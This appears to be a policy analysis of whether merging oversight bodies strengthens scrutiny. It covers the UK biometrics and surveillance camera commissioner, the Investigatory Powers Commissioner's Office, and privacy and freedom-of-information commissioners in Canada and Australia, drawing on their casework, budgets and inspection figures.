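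The planned abolition also affected the appointment. Eastaugh took the post for a limited time, according to *Annual report of the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner laid in Parliament*, and his report appeared some months after he had left. In *Commissioner welcomes Annual Report for England and Wales*, Brian Plastow, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, linked the planned abolition to limited independent oversight in England and Wales. Two separate commissioners whose offices were due to close would probably have been affected in the same way, as none of this follows from one person holding both offices.

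### An empty office

Eastaugh left in mid-August 2024. The new government appointed Francesca Whitelaw, a barrister, as interim Biometrics Commissioner from 1 July 2025, and Webster took over both offices on 1 November. England and Wales therefore had no Biometrics Commissioner for ten and a half months and no Surveillance Camera Commissioner for fourteen and a half.

Under the 2012 Act, only the commissioner personally can decide biometric cases, so staff kept preparing recommendations that nobody could act on. When Whitelaw arrived, about 550 national security determinations and 234 police applications were waiting. The delay mostly favoured the police, who may lawfully keep the biometrics in a national security case until a commissioner reviews it. But they also risked losing some biometrics, because the computer system deletes them when a determination expires. Counter-terrorism police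 found some determinations that would expire before anyone had reviewed them, and officials had to send these back to chief officers to decide whether to renew them.

Whitelaw reviewed 136 determinations by 30 October 2025, but the backlog rose to 677. About 263 new determinations must therefore have arrived in four months, or 66 a month, while she reviewed about 40 a month once she had access to the system. The fastest pace in the published figures since 2020 is 77 a month. Even at that pace, with 66 new cases arriving each month, a commissioner would need about five years to clear the backlog, and Webster's term is two years. Some of the inflow may have been temporary, because forces were renewing determinations that were about to expire. The queue of police applications, however, shrank to 150.

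Because of the joint appointment, one departure left both offices vacant at once. But the government meant to abolish both posts, so it would have had little reason to fill either even if they had been separate, and its successor took about a year to fill them. The backlog comes from the rule that only the commissioner may decide a case. Webster asked for a law letting deputies decide cases too, and cited IPCO and the ICO as precedents. The abandoned bill would have handled this better, because IPCO has deputies and a panel of judicial commissioners who could have kept deciding cases. Parliament could also have solved the problem without a merger, by amending the 2012 Act to provide for a deputy.

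The camera office had no casework and therefore no backlog, so the harm there is much harder to see. According to the Home Office, the Metropolitan Police reported more than 700 arrests from live facial recognition between January and September 2025. There was no Surveillance Camera Commissioner during those months, though other bodies, including the ICO and the police inspectorate, could still ask questions. A camera commissioner might have changed little, given the office's weak powers. But when ministers needed a stopgap, they filled only the biometrics half of the job, which had a backlog, and Whitelaw expected her successor's main task to be clearing it. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument that countable work draws effort away from work that is hard to count.

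### Why did refusals fall?

Whitelaw's report includes casework figures going back to 2013, so readers can compare the years before and after the joint appointment. The first set covers police applications to keep the biometrics of people without a conviction. The percentages exclude applications that forces withdrew or that still awaited a decision.

| Year of application | Applications | Approved | Refused | Share refused |
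|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2020 (separate commissioner) | 107 a year | 500 in all | 175 in all | 26% |
| 2021 (joint appointment begins) | 117 | 95 | 18 | 16% |
| 2022 | 127 | 112 | 6 | 5% |
| 2023 | 195 | 180 | 9 | 5% |
| 2024 (vacant from August) | 221 | 106 | 0 | 0% |

By 2023, under the joint appointment, the office was deciding far more applications than it ever had with a separate commissioner. But refusals almost disappeared, whereas the refusal rate had been at least 16% every year from 2014 to 2020.

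Refusals may have fallen partly because applications improved. The office sends forces a quarterly update on good practice, and 51 people from 23 forces attended a workshop it held in June 2025 on notifying the people concerned. If forces learn what a commissioner will refuse and stop asking for it, refusals fall because scrutiny has worked. The mix of cases could also have changed. Over the whole period to June 2024, commissioners refused about 26% of applications involving sexual crimes but only 8% of those involving assaults, so a shift from the first kind to the second would lower the overall rate even if commissioners were as strict as ever. Such a shift can't explain the whole fall, though, because commissioners refused under 4% of the decided applications made from 2022 to 2024, and no type of offence has a long-run refusal rate below 8%, apart from a small miscellaneous group.

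Commissioners may also have become easier to satisfy. One person now had two jobs and, by 2023, received nearly twice as many applications as the earlier average. The office had also come to see growth in applications as a success. Whitelaw called the upward trend positive and was encouraged that new forces were applying. That attitude is slightly awkward for a body that decides whether those forces may keep people's DNA, especially as it usually hears only the police's side. Subjects objected in about 6% of cases in 2024 and early 2025, compared with 10.5% in 2018.

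The timing doesn't show why the refusal rate fell. Sampson was in post for most of 2021, when the rate was within its old range, and the sharp fall came in 2022. Either a gradual improvement in applications or a growing workload would fit that pattern. A blind re-check of applications from 2017 and 2023 would help distinguish the two explanations.

The figures for national security determinations are less regular. A commissioner either supports the chief officer's decision or challenges it, and a request for more information counts as a challenge. The office changed its reporting periods several times, so the comparison has to be by month.

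| Period | Who reviewed | Cases per month | Share challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Separate commissioner | 20 | 35% |
| January 2021 – March 2022 | Mostly Sampson, both offices | 77 | 20% |
| April 2022 – March 2023 | Sampson, both offices | 53 | 31% |
| April – December 2023 | Sampson, then Eastaugh | 32 | 20% |
| January – mid-August 2024 | Eastaugh, both offices | 32 | 7% |
| July – October 2025 | Whitelaw, biometrics only | 40 | 13% |

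These shares are rough because a case that a commissioner challenges may come back and be counted again. The data from before the joint appointment also covers only one year, the first of the pandemic. Even so, Sampson reviewed many more cases a month than his predecessor had in 2020, and in his second full year he challenged nearly as large a share of them. Eastaugh, who also held both offices, challenged the smallest share, but his job was temporary and the body he worked in was about to close. Whitelaw, who held only one office, challenged a larger share than Eastaugh and a smaller share than Sampson, though on only 136 cases.

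Rates were not consistently low under commissioners who held both posts and high under those who held one, as one would expect if the joint appointment had weakened this scrutiny. Differences between individual commissioners, and perhaps the prospect of closure, seem to have mattered at least as much. The evidence that the joint appointment weakened scrutiny is stronger for police applications, because refusals fell far below a seven-year baseline, but too many other things changed at the same time to establish the cause.

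### A watchdog that could go to court

In December 2025 the government opened a consultation on a new legal framework for police use of facial recognition and similar technologies. It proposed a single oversight body that would combine the commissioner's two offices with the Forensic Science Regulator, which sets quality standards for forensic work in criminal cases. In its response of 4 November 2026, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the Home Office promised an independent body that would "consolidate and expand" existing oversight roles, monitor compliance and enforce standards. The framework would also cover public bodies outside law enforcement.

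The most important change is in the watchdog's powers. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), it will advise on standards, scrutinise police use and make recommendations to ministers. In extreme cases, it can ask a court for an injunction to stop a force that breaks the rules from using the technology. No holder of the camera commissioner's office has had a similar power. If scrutiny of facial recognition improves after the merger, the new powers will probably have contributed more than the merger itself, since Parliament could have given them to the existing commissioner.

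In 2023 ministers said that several bodies already did similar work, so some duties could lapse. In 2025 the Home Office again complained of a "patchwork", but concluded that one body should take on more. It listed seven overseers of police use of facial recognition: the commissioner, the Forensic Science Regulator, the ICO, IPCO, the police inspectorate, the College of Policing and the elected police and crime commissioners. The consultation proposed merging the first two. A chief constable with a new camera system would still answer to most of these overseers, but would have a clear first point of contact on biometrics.

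The consultation asked whether forensic regulation and the commissioner's work are similar enough to belong together. Webster, who supports the single body, described their functions as legally distinct, with an overlap around the evidential quality of camera footage, which is a fairly small overlap. A better reason for joining them is the need to test whether facial recognition algorithms work equally well on different groups of people. The regulator's experience of scientific standards would help, and an office costing £0.65 million a year could hardly do the testing alone. The risk is that the merger dilutes expertise, since the commissioner's two offices account for only about 30% of the combined spending of the bodies to be merged, and that money is split between two quite different kinds of work.

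Another difficulty is that the new body may have to help the police as well as restrain them. The Home Office wants police to "make the most of that technology" under the framework, and it expects clearer rules to increase the use of facial recognition. Webster also wants a regulator that encourages appropriate use. In Carrigan's study of American agencies, this combination of roles was associated with poor performance. Advising forces on the lawful use of cameras need not conflict with inspecting that use, but if ministers judged the body by how quickly forces adopted the technology, it would find it awkward to seek an injunction.

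Webster had also wanted the regulator to own the code of practice, whereas the government intends to write it in consultation with the regulator. On 17 November 2026, in the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the plan overall but asked for more detail on the regulator's powers, on whether its resources and specialist expertise would match its responsibilities, and on what Parliament would put in the Act and what it would leave to the code. His support for replacing the existing offices carries some weight because he co-authored the study that opposed abolition, though few commissioners would object to a larger office with stronger powers.

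The answers depend on the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet introduced to Parliament when Webster made his statement. Eight days later, the Home Affairs Committee announced an investigation into police technology (*New inquiry*, 2026), in which MPs can ask the same questions.

They might also ask how the Home Office will know whether the merger has worked. It says it will measure success by the reaction of the public, the police and others, and will consider a review after at least three years. It also intends to monitor data from forces on how they use the technology. Neither the reactions nor the usage data would show whether the watchdog finds faults. The commissioner's own tables provide a baseline for the biometric casework, but nothing comparable exists for the camera work.

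### Between £2.2 million and £7.0 million a year

The Home Office estimated that the new body would cost between £2.2 million and £7.0 million a year to run, in 2025–26 prices. The lower figure adds the commissioner's £0.65 million to the Forensic Science Regulator's £1.55 million. The upper figure is IPCO's average annual cost over its first three years, adjusted for inflation. The proposal's headline cost of £0.5 million excludes these running costs and covers little more than a team to set the body up and the time police officers will spend reading its guidance.

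The lower figure, £2.2 million, is what the existing offices cost. According to the assessment, even the smallest version of the new body would have additional responsibilities, but the figure includes no money for them. Inspecting 43 police forces, several national agencies and other public bodies would cost money, so the figure is credible only if the new powers go largely unused.

It is less clear whether £7.0 million is still a sensible upper limit. The Home Office chose IPCO for comparison because the new body might have to authorise individual uses of the technology in advance, as IPCO's judicial commissioners do for covert surveillance. The November announcement describes standards, scrutiny and enforcement instead. If the plan no longer includes advance approval, the new body would not have one of the more expensive duties on which the estimate was based.

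Other evidence suggests the watchdog would need a larger budget. IPCO was still being set up during part of its first three years, so its spending then may understate what an established body costs. The original proposal covered only law enforcement, but the government has since decided to extend the framework to other public bodies, and councils run many of the cameras in public places. Independent testing of algorithms is slow and expensive, as Webster warned. The amount to inspect is also growing, since the government has spent £11 million, five times the lower estimate of the watchdog's annual budget, to triple the number of facial recognition vans.

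The Home Office called £7.0 million a "rough order of magnitude", and it is probably still good enough for that. But it is a poor upper limit on the budget of a body that has to test algorithms, inspect forces and councils, and work through a backlog of biometric cases at the same time. The £4.8 million difference between the two estimates would pay for about 59 people at the rate the Home Office assumes for its own set-up team, so the answer to Webster's question about resources could determine whether the watchdog has inspectors to send out or mainly decides cases.

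## Did merging three UK covert surveillance watchdogs strengthen inspection?

IPCO, whose costs the Home Office used to price the new facial recognition watchdog, is itself the product of a merger. In September 2017 it took over from three commissioners who oversaw the state's covert powers:

- The Interception of Communications Commissioner oversaw phone tapping and the collection of communications data, which is the who, where, when and how of a message but not its content.
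- The Chief Surveillance Commissioner oversaw covert surveillance by the police and other law enforcement agencies, including their use of informants and bugs.
- The Intelligence Services Commissioner oversaw covert surveillance and informants at the intelligence agencies: MI5, MI6 and GCHQ.

One of these mandates was defined by a surveillance technique and the other two by type of organisation. So if MI5 tapped a suspect's phone and also ran an informant among his friends, different commissioners oversaw the tap and the informant.

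*Investigatory Powers Bill*, a UK government factsheet on the law that created IPCO, says three reviews agreed that oversight should be stronger: one by the barrister David Anderson, one by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, and one by a panel at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank. The factsheet also argues for a merger, on the grounds that three bodies with overlapping duties were more confusing than a "single, authoritative body" with the skills and resources it needed. The overlap probably did cause confusion, but skills and resources would also have strengthened three separate bodies.

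### The judges' veto

Besides merging the commissioners, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 gave senior judges, called Judicial Commissioners, a veto over the most intrusive warrants, such as those for tapping phones, hacking devices and collecting data in bulk. A minister or senior officer still makes the first decision, but except in urgent cases the warrant can't take effect until a judge approves it. The Act also let the new commissioner tell people when a serious error had harmed them, and the government promised him dedicated legal and technical staff.

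The veto has had some effect. The Home Office's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016 (IPA 2016)* (2023), a review of how the law had worked, describes a 2019 case in which MI5 wanted to renew a warrant to intercept a suspect's communications and hack his devices. MI5 had obtained nothing under the old warrant and couldn't obtain anything while he was in custody, but it wanted to be ready if he got out. The judge refused because administrative convenience did not justify the intrusion.

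That is good evidence for having judges approve warrants, but little evidence about the effect of the merger. Parliament could have attached judges to the three existing offices, and one of those judges could have refused the same renewal. Assessing the merger requires looking at inspection, which the old commissioners already carried out.

### Looking for a baseline

The Home Office's review compared IPCO's spending with a forecast, and the errors IPCO investigated in one year with those in the next, but neither comparison included the three offices that IPCO replaced. The natural baseline would be those offices' inspections, staff and budgets in, say, 2014 to 2016.

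Tables in IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) count the errors that the three intelligence agencies made when using covert powers. The tables go back to 2017, when the old offices were in charge for two thirds of the year.

| Year | All errors | Errors excluding communications data |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 85 | 85 |
| 2018 | 106 | 58 |
| 2019 | 218 | 161 |

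Total recorded errors rose by a quarter in IPCO's first full year. But the tables list no communications data errors for 2017 and 48 for 2018, which looks more like a change in record-keeping than a sudden increase in carelessness. Excluding communications data, errors fell by about a third that year and then nearly tripled.

It is hard to learn much from either column because the bodies IPCO oversees report most of their errors themselves. By 2024 the agencies' total had reached 333. Much of that year's increase came from MI5's use of large sets of personal data, where errors rose from 43 to 113 after MI5 began checking its staff's records more strictly. Most of the extra errors were typing mistakes. The total can therefore rise or fall with how closely an agency checks for errors.

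The spending figures look better for IPCO. The Home Office had forecast an average cost of £7.4 million a year, in 2016 prices. Over its first three full years, IPCO spent about £6.2 million a year in 2022–23 prices, so adjusting for inflation widens the gap. However, the forecast included the cost of extra work for the agencies and ministries IPCO oversees, which the £6.2 million leaves out, and the Home Office acknowledged that the figures aren't directly comparable. They also don't show what the merger saved, because that depends on what three separate offices would have cost with the judges added.

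IPCO also spent less than its budget in 2019–20 and 2020–21, which could mean that it was efficient or that it had unfilled posts. The pandemic presumably reduced travel spending a good deal in the second year.

### 393 inspections and 300,000 approvals

In 2024 IPCO carried out 393 inspections and approved more than 300,000 applications and warrants. Nearly all the approvals, about 298,000 when the monthly figures are added up, were for communications data, such as records of which phones called a missing person.

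Until 1 March 2024, the Office for Communications Data Authorisations (OCDA), which opened in 2019, decided communications data requests. It then merged with IPCO, which kept its own name. Totals from before and after that date are therefore not comparable, and the 2024 figure includes two months when OCDA was formally separate. Staff numbers are not comparable either. IPCO began with about 70 people and now has about 150, but the later figure includes those who decide communications data requests. Spending reached £15.3 million in 2024–25, but that doesn't mean inspectors have more than twice the money they had in 2019.

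The inspection count is a better guide to scrutiny, though a rough one. It breaks down as follows:

| Organisations inspected in 2024 | Inspections |
|---|---|
| Police and other law enforcement | 157 |
| Local authorities | 84 |
| Other public bodies | 59 |
| Prisons | 53 |
| Intelligence agencies and Ministry of Defence | 36 |
| Ministries that issue warrants | 4 |

More than a third of the inspections were of councils and miscellaneous public bodies, and IPCO found nothing in them that it thought worth including in its annual report. They were still useful, because IPCO could only learn this by inspecting. But every team visit counts as one inspection, so a remote check on a council that hardly uses its powers adds as much to the total as a visit to MI5. IPCO has increased the number of remote inspections to save money. Since 2023 it has first asked councils for a written account of their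 compliance, then decided from that whether an inspector needs to visit. This is a sensible way to use scarce inspectors, but it makes the total harder to interpret.

Some of the work was clearly thorough. In 2024 inspectors visited every undercover policing unit in the UK, interviewed the staff and examined a selection of operations at each. This review, the first of its kind, produced 17 recommendations, and the police lead for undercover work accepted them all. IPCO must also inspect an undercover operation before a judge can renew an officer's deployment beyond a year, and these renewals rose from about six a month in 2023 to more than ten a month in 2024. The Chief Surveillance Commissioner's mandate already covered undercover policing before the merger, so it isn't obvious that either task needed a merged body.

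### Approving a request and inspecting its use

The 2024 merger put the people who approve communications data requests in the same organisation as those who inspect what the police do with them. The 2016 Act had already combined these roles for warrants by making the Judicial Commissioners responsible for both.

Combining the two jobs can help inspectors notice problems. Police forces grade their requests by urgency, and IPCO aims to decide the most urgent within six working hours. Between 2019 and April 2024, the share of requests graded most urgent more than doubled, to 25%, which delayed routine ones. Staff handling the requests could see the queue growing, and inspectors could see why. They found that some forces were misusing the grade. IPCO raised this with those forces, and by November the share had fallen to 18%. The share had risen while OCDA was separate and fell within months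 of the merger, which is consistent with the merger having helped. But the two offices could have exchanged the same information without merging, and they had been combining their back-office work since 2020.

IPCO benefited more from the combination in a dispute with MI5 about data held by American technology companies. A request to one company might return a contact list, while the same request to another might return several years of messages. IPCO thought MI5 was paying too little attention to this difference. MI5 offered to record the period it wanted data from and suggested that inspectors could check the records later. IPCO instead required MI5 and every other authority to tell the judge reviewing a decision to target somebody what period they wanted data from. A body that only inspected could have recommended this change, but would have needed another body to require it.

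The drawback is that the invented Police Technology Inspectorate would have a conflict of interest when its inspectors found one of its own mistaken approvals. IPCO's inspectors may well be candid about such mistakes, but outsiders can't easily check unless someone independent re-examines a sample of approved requests.

Approvals can also crowd out inspections, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about countable work suggests. A request for phone data has a target time and a detective waiting for the answer, while an inspection can usually wait a month. Demand for communications data rose by 31.5% between 2020 and 2024. IPCO reported that its inspections rose too, so the totals show no sign of crowding out yet, but they don't show whether each inspection remained as thorough.

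### Eight new duties and a tighter budget

IPCO lists eight duties it has taken on since 2017 without any extra money. It now checks, among other things:

- how British agencies share intelligence about detainees held overseas
- how GCHQ decides what to do about weaknesses it finds in technology
- how the police and agencies authorise informants to commit crimes
- whether British authorities keep to an agreement with the United States on access to data

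Some of the eight add a lot of work and others add little. A single watchdog with security clearance is an obvious choice for any new duty that involves secrets, whereas with three commissioners a minister would have had to consider which one to give it to. The abandoned plan to move biometric casework to the single watchdog would have added another duty.

The home secretary gave IPCO £15.31 million for 2025–26, which IPCO describes as a cut of about 4% from its previous budget of £15.9 million. The new allocation roughly matches the £15.29 million IPCO actually spent from that budget. After inflation, it is still a cut, and IPCO expected communications data requests to rise by another 8–9% in 2025. It had already delayed one computer project that was supposed to save staff time.

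IPCO had also reduced its judges' working time. In October 2024 the number of Judicial Commissioners went from 15 to 13, and each now works 80 days a year instead of 90. The annual total fell by 23%, from 1,350 days to 1,040. IPCO said the change would not reduce its service on authorisations, and it reorganised the judges' work so that they could give more support to inspections. It may be able to do both if the old arrangement was wasteful, but it will have fewer judges' days to draw on in the next emergency.

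The Home Office's review criticised the Act for making no provision for temporary judges. During the pandemic, IPCO announced that its commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, had appointed ten under special coronavirus legislation.

When IPCO submitted its report in July 2025, it still didn't know its funding for 2026–27 and 2027–28. It had told the government that it couldn't find further savings without changing how it works. More cuts could mean less frequent or shallower inspections, slower decisions on communications data, or both. IPCO warned that slower decisions could hold up police investigations and harm victims of crime. If money runs short, inspection is easier to cut, because chief constables would notice slower decisions but hardly anyone outside IPCO would notice if an inspector read 20 files at a police force instead of 40.

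The published accounts would not reveal such a cut, because they divide IPCO's spending into categories such as pay, travel, buildings and computers. Pay took £11.0 million of the £15.3 million in 2024–25, but the accounts don't separate the inspectors' pay from that of the people who decide requests. When OCDA was a separate office, it was at least possible to distinguish the two. A table of spending by function would make that possible again at almost no cost.

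IPCO also depends on the Home Office for resources, which is awkward because it inspects the department. Under the 2016 Act, the home secretary provides the staff and facilities she considers necessary, after consulting the commissioner and with Treasury approval of staff numbers. IPCO has complained for years about an ageing computer system that the department runs and the police use to manage intercepted material. The Home Office planned to replace it in 2020, then delayed the replacement to 2025–26. In July 2024 it abandoned a central replacement and left the agencies to build their own. IPCO's published report called the lack of a coherent plan "unacceptable". This suggests that its dependence on the department hasn't stopped it from criticising the department openly, though years of complaints have not produced a new system.

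### Why did serious errors fall?

The Home Office's review concluded from limited evidence that the new oversight framework appeared to be successful. Its main figures concern serious errors, which are mistakes by public authorities that cause somebody significant prejudice or harm. In 2019 IPCO investigated 18 possible cases and judged 14 serious. In 2020 it investigated 29 and judged 4 serious, so the share fell from 78% to 14%. The Home Office warned against drawing strong conclusions from such small numbers, but still took them to show an overall increase in safeguarding and oversight.

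Something probably changed between 2019 and 2020, but it may not have been the quality of the safeguards. Although the numbers are small, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times if an investigated case had been equally likely to be serious in both years.

A change in the mix of cases could explain the lower share of serious errors. Telecoms companies caused 13 of the 29 errors in 2020, and under the Act only a public authority's mistake can count as a serious error. Without those 13, 4 of the remaining 16 errors were serious, or 25%, which is still far below the 78% in 2019. The review gives no similar breakdown for 2019, so that year's figure can't be corrected in the same way. IPCO may also have begun to investigate milder cases, which would lower the share but wouldn't by itself reduce the number of serious errors from 14 to 4.

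The pandemic also changed both what the police did and how inspectors worked. The review drew most of its examples from 2019 because inspections changed in the following years, but it used 2020 for the most important comparison.

The threshold may have moved as well, since IPCO decides which harm is significant. In a case described in its 2024 report, police investigating child grooming relied on an incomplete internet address, so they visited and questioned residents who had nothing to do with the grooming. IPCO judged that the visit had not caused significant harm. The residents might disagree, and a few such judgments could change the percentage a great deal.

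As with the Drone Inspector's figures, the fall could also mean that inspectors were noticing less. The later numbers are no easier to interpret. IPCO found no serious errors in 2024 and four in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026). Treating these counts as a measure of safeguards would imply that safeguards were perfect in 2024 and worse a year later, which is implausible.

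In its review, the Home Office was fairly open about what it could not establish. It had no data on how far the Act had disrupted crime, partly because the operations are secret. It had not polled people before the Act, so it couldn't tell whether public understanding had improved. It put no monetary value on IPCO's benefits and said a well-evidenced assessment of the Act's benefits had not been possible. The Home Office was reviewing its own law and a body it funds, which is a reason to give these admissions more weight than the favourable conclusion.

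### The documents the Foreign Secretary withheld

The best evidence that a single watchdog has influence comes from a dispute with the Foreign Office. The foreign secretary can authorise the intelligence agencies to do things abroad that would otherwise be unlawful. In November 2023, inspectors reading applications for these authorisations asked to see other documents that some applications mentioned, and the Foreign Office refused. Officials referred the matter to David Cameron, then foreign secretary. On 3 July 2024 he also refused, on the ground that the documents were outside IPCO's remit. He thought a summary of his conclusions was enough.

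No public authority had refused IPCO a document before. Leveson reviewed the question himself and concluded that the foreign secretary had got the law wrong. The general election the day after the refusal brought in a new foreign secretary. Leveson sent him the legal analysis and formally requested the documents, using his power to compel disclosure. IPCO received them in September 2024 and later got similar documents promptly when it asked.

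A well-known former judge with lawyers on his staff was probably harder to refuse than a small office would have been. But the power to compel disclosure also mattered, and Parliament can give that power to a watchdog of any size. The change of government helped too, since the new minister could give way without reversing his own decision. It is hard to know what would have happened if Cameron had stayed.

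The dispute also shows how much an inspector depends on knowing what to ask for. IPCO learned of the documents only because the applications mentioned them. It then waited about ten months to read them, and in that time it could not fully check authorisations that the foreign secretary had already relied on.

### Missing memory sticks

IPCO has been less successful in getting GCHQ to keep track of its storage devices. In 2023 it asked GCHQ and MI5 to check what had happened to their memory sticks, laptops and similar equipment. Both agencies were unable to find a considerable number of devices that might have held classified material, some of it top secret, though encryption or a PIN protected most of them. In its report for 2024, IPCO described new tracking procedures and said it was keeping the matter under review.

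The problem was still unresolved when the next report came out in October 2026. Martin (2026), in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices*, reported that GCHQ estimated its losses "in the thousands" and that Leveson said the agency still lacked a clear enough picture of how many devices were missing, where they were and whether it could recover them. IPCO was disappointed at how long the investigation had taken. A GCHQ spokesperson replied that the problem was with its records and that it had acted on all of IPCO's recommendations.

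IPCO did well to find the fault and return to it, and publishing it embarrassed GCHQ. But while merging the commissioners gave IPCO a wider view of the agencies, it gave IPCO no way to make GCHQ count its memory sticks. The fault took at least three years to correct.

Publication can be slow. IPCO (2025) apologised in a spring newsletter for the delay to its report on 2023. Leveson sent the report on 2024 to the prime minister in July 2025, but Parliament did not receive it until December. Outsiders now depend even more on what he chooses to publish, because a law passed in 2024 added IPCO to the list of security bodies exempt from freedom of information requests. Leveson has said that he still intends to be as open as security allows.

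### Agent X

The case of an MI5 informant known as Agent X reflects worse on IPCO, though perhaps less than it first appears. He was a right-wing extremist who, according to a BBC investigation, abused two former partners and used his MI5 work to frighten one of them, known as Beth. When the attorney general went to court to stop the BBC identifying him, an MI5 witness testified that the agency had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying who its informants are. In fact, an MI5 media officer had told a BBC journalist that Agent X was an informant (The Straits Times, *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence*, 2026).

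MI5 misled three courts in this way. In July 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence agencies, blamed "systemic failures" for missed chances to correct the false account, according to ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026). In November the High Court decided against contempt proceedings but said police could pass any evidence of a crime to prosecutors.

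IPCO, which oversees MI5's use of informants, had looked into the case and mentioned an investigation in its report for 2023. It did no inspection work on the matter in 2024, while the litigation continued. It promised to say more about its own involvement in its report for 2025.

The lie, however, was about a conversation with a journalist. An inspector who reads an informant's file can check whether MI5 had proper authority to use him and whether it managed the risks he posed. But the file may not record a press officer's phone calls, and inspectors don't normally check what MI5 tells a court. The old Intelligence Services Commissioner would have had the same difficulty, so the failure can't be blamed on the merger.

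The case does challenge the idea that one authoritative body can be enough. The journalist knew that MI5's evidence was false from having been on the phone call. Landau's argument for duplication depends on checks that fail independently, and a broadcaster with its own sources is about as independent of IPCO as a check can be. After the tribunal's findings, the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, promised "urgent action" to strengthen oversight of MI5. Extra inspectors would help with missing memory sticks and badly written warrants, but they would probably not have heard the call that showed MI5's evidence was false.

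## What happens when data protection authorities are merged or given other duties?

IPCO's three predecessors all oversaw the use of covert powers, so there was little reason to worry that their aims would clash. Many data protection authorities, the independent bodies that enforce the law on personal data, also oversee freedom of information (FOI). This means they hear appeals from people who asked the government for documents and didn't get them. These two roles are more likely to clash, because the same office tries to keep personal records private and to get official records released. Canada considered combining the roles but kept two offices, whereas Australia combined them.

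### Why Canada kept two commissioners

Canada's privacy and access to information laws took effect on the same day in 1983, each with its own commissioner. Over the next twenty years, governments, MPs or the commissioners considered merging the two offices six times. In 2005 the justice minister asked Gérard La Forest, a retired Supreme Court judge, for advice. His report, *The Offices of the Information and Privacy Commissioners* (La Forest, 2005), examined a full merger and a joint appointment, and recommended neither.

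He expected a merger to save little money. The information office cost C$4.8 million in 2004–05 and the privacy office C$11.2 million. Both had backlogs, and neither had investigators to spare. The offices had shared administrative staff until 2002, and there were some signs that working for two bosses had divided the staff's loyalties.

Supporters of a merger argued that one commissioner would balance privacy against openness, whereas two would give officials conflicting advice. La Forest found that the two commissioners rarely disagreed. In 14 reported court cases about refusals to release personal information, the Privacy Commissioner had opposed the Information Commissioner only twice, and the court had sided with the Information Commissioner both times. La Forest thought the commissioners' public disagreements were healthy, though a committee of MPs had called them an "unseemly spectacle".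 Many of the commissioners he consulted said such debates had improved proposed laws.

The best evidence for merging came from the provinces and territories, each of which had one office for both privacy and access to information. Provincial commissioners seemed to get on better with their governments over access requests than the federal one did. La Forest suggested that, because privacy work is mostly consultation, officials who have worked well with a commissioner on privacy may be less hostile when the same person asks them to release a document. He accepted that a single federal commissioner would probably be somewhat better at promoting openness.

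La Forest objected mainly that one person wouldn't have enough time to do both jobs. The Information Commissioner, John Reid, personally reviewed about 90% of complaints, and because he could only recommend the release of a document, his standing with officials mattered. The Privacy Commissioner's work was expanding to cover private companies and new surveillance technologies. La Forest feared that a merged office would neglect research and advice on privacy to keep up with access complaints. Some of the people he consulted said this was already happening in several provinces, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of countable work would predict.

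La Forest's verdict depended partly on his decision to put the burden of proof on supporters of a merger. He thought neither arrangement was clearly better in the abstract. He had less than four months, did no detailed study of the offices' finances and spoke to hardly any federal officials. He relied heavily on commissioners, who may have wanted to protect their jobs. But the provincial commissioners were satisfied with their own combined offices and still opposed a federal merger or hesitated to endorse it, which is harder to explain by self-interest. Reid had proposed the merger himself in 2003, but changed his mind after almost everyone who responded disagreed.

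Jennifer Stoddart, who was Privacy Commissioner during the review, later told MPs that Canada was probably one of the last places with separate commissioners, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

### Three posts and one person in Australia

The Australian Law Reform Commission and another advisory body considered a similar merger in 1995 and concluded, as La Forest noted, that privacy and openness each needed a "clearly identifiable and unambiguous advocate". Australia merged the two functions anyway in 2010 by creating the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). Each function could still have its own advocate, because the law provided for a Privacy Commissioner and an FOI Commissioner as well as an Information Commissioner.

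In 2014 the government proposed abolishing the office and dividing its work among other agencies. The bill lapsed in the Senate at the end of the year. According to the *Strategic Review* (2024) of the office by the consultancy Nous Group, the FOI post then stood empty from 2015 until mid-2021, while one person held the other two posts and so led an office meant to have three leaders. A budget note by the OAIC shows that other agencies returned FOI money only in 2017 and 2018. The abolition plan, like the one for the British biometrics office, had lasting effects even though it never became law.

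La Forest had expected FOI complaints to crowd out privacy work, but in Australia the FOI side went without a commissioner for six years. FOI requests often embarrass the government, which appoints the commissioners, while many privacy cases concern companies. That may not be why ministers left the post empty, but the vacancy shows how a government could weaken the part of a merged body it likes least without abolishing the whole body.

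The office's budget grew from about A$10 million to A$46 million over the decade to 2023–24, when it had 193 staff. However, half of that money was temporary, and the office had duties under about 37 laws. From 2015, applications for reviews of FOI refusals grew by about 7% a year, faster than staff could handle them, and by 2022–23 the average review took 9.8 months.

Nous Group estimated that about 60% of the office's regulatory effort went on individual complaints and reviews, and about 20% on investigation and enforcement. One staff member described a "timid regulatory posture" and said the organisations the office regulated weren't worried about it. The study also lists signs of a tougher approach. The office brought its first civil case in 2020, against Facebook, and later opened investigations into large data breaches at three companies. In 2020, while the FOI post was still empty,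 it also investigated the Department of Home Affairs for missing FOI deadlines, and the department's handling of requests improved significantly.

Separate privacy and FOI offices would also have faced rising caseloads, so the merger didn't cause the whole backlog. But it seems to have brought few of the expected benefits. More than thirteen years after the merger, the office still had a separate enforcement policy for each area, and one executive complained that the agency had no focus beyond those of its individual branches.

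In 2023 the government decided to appoint a different person to each of the three posts, starting in February 2024. Two trade site articles, Government Career's *FOI backlog tackled* and GRC Report's *Australia’s Information Commissioner Highlights Progress on Privacy & Access Rights*, give totals and growth rates for FOI reviews. The approximate figures below follow from those rates.

| Year (July to June) | Applications received | Reviews finished | Change in backlog |
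|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | about 1,650 | about 1,520 | up about 120 |
| 2023–24 | 1,762 | 1,753 | up 9 |
| 2024–25 | about 2,130 | 2,470 | down about 340 |

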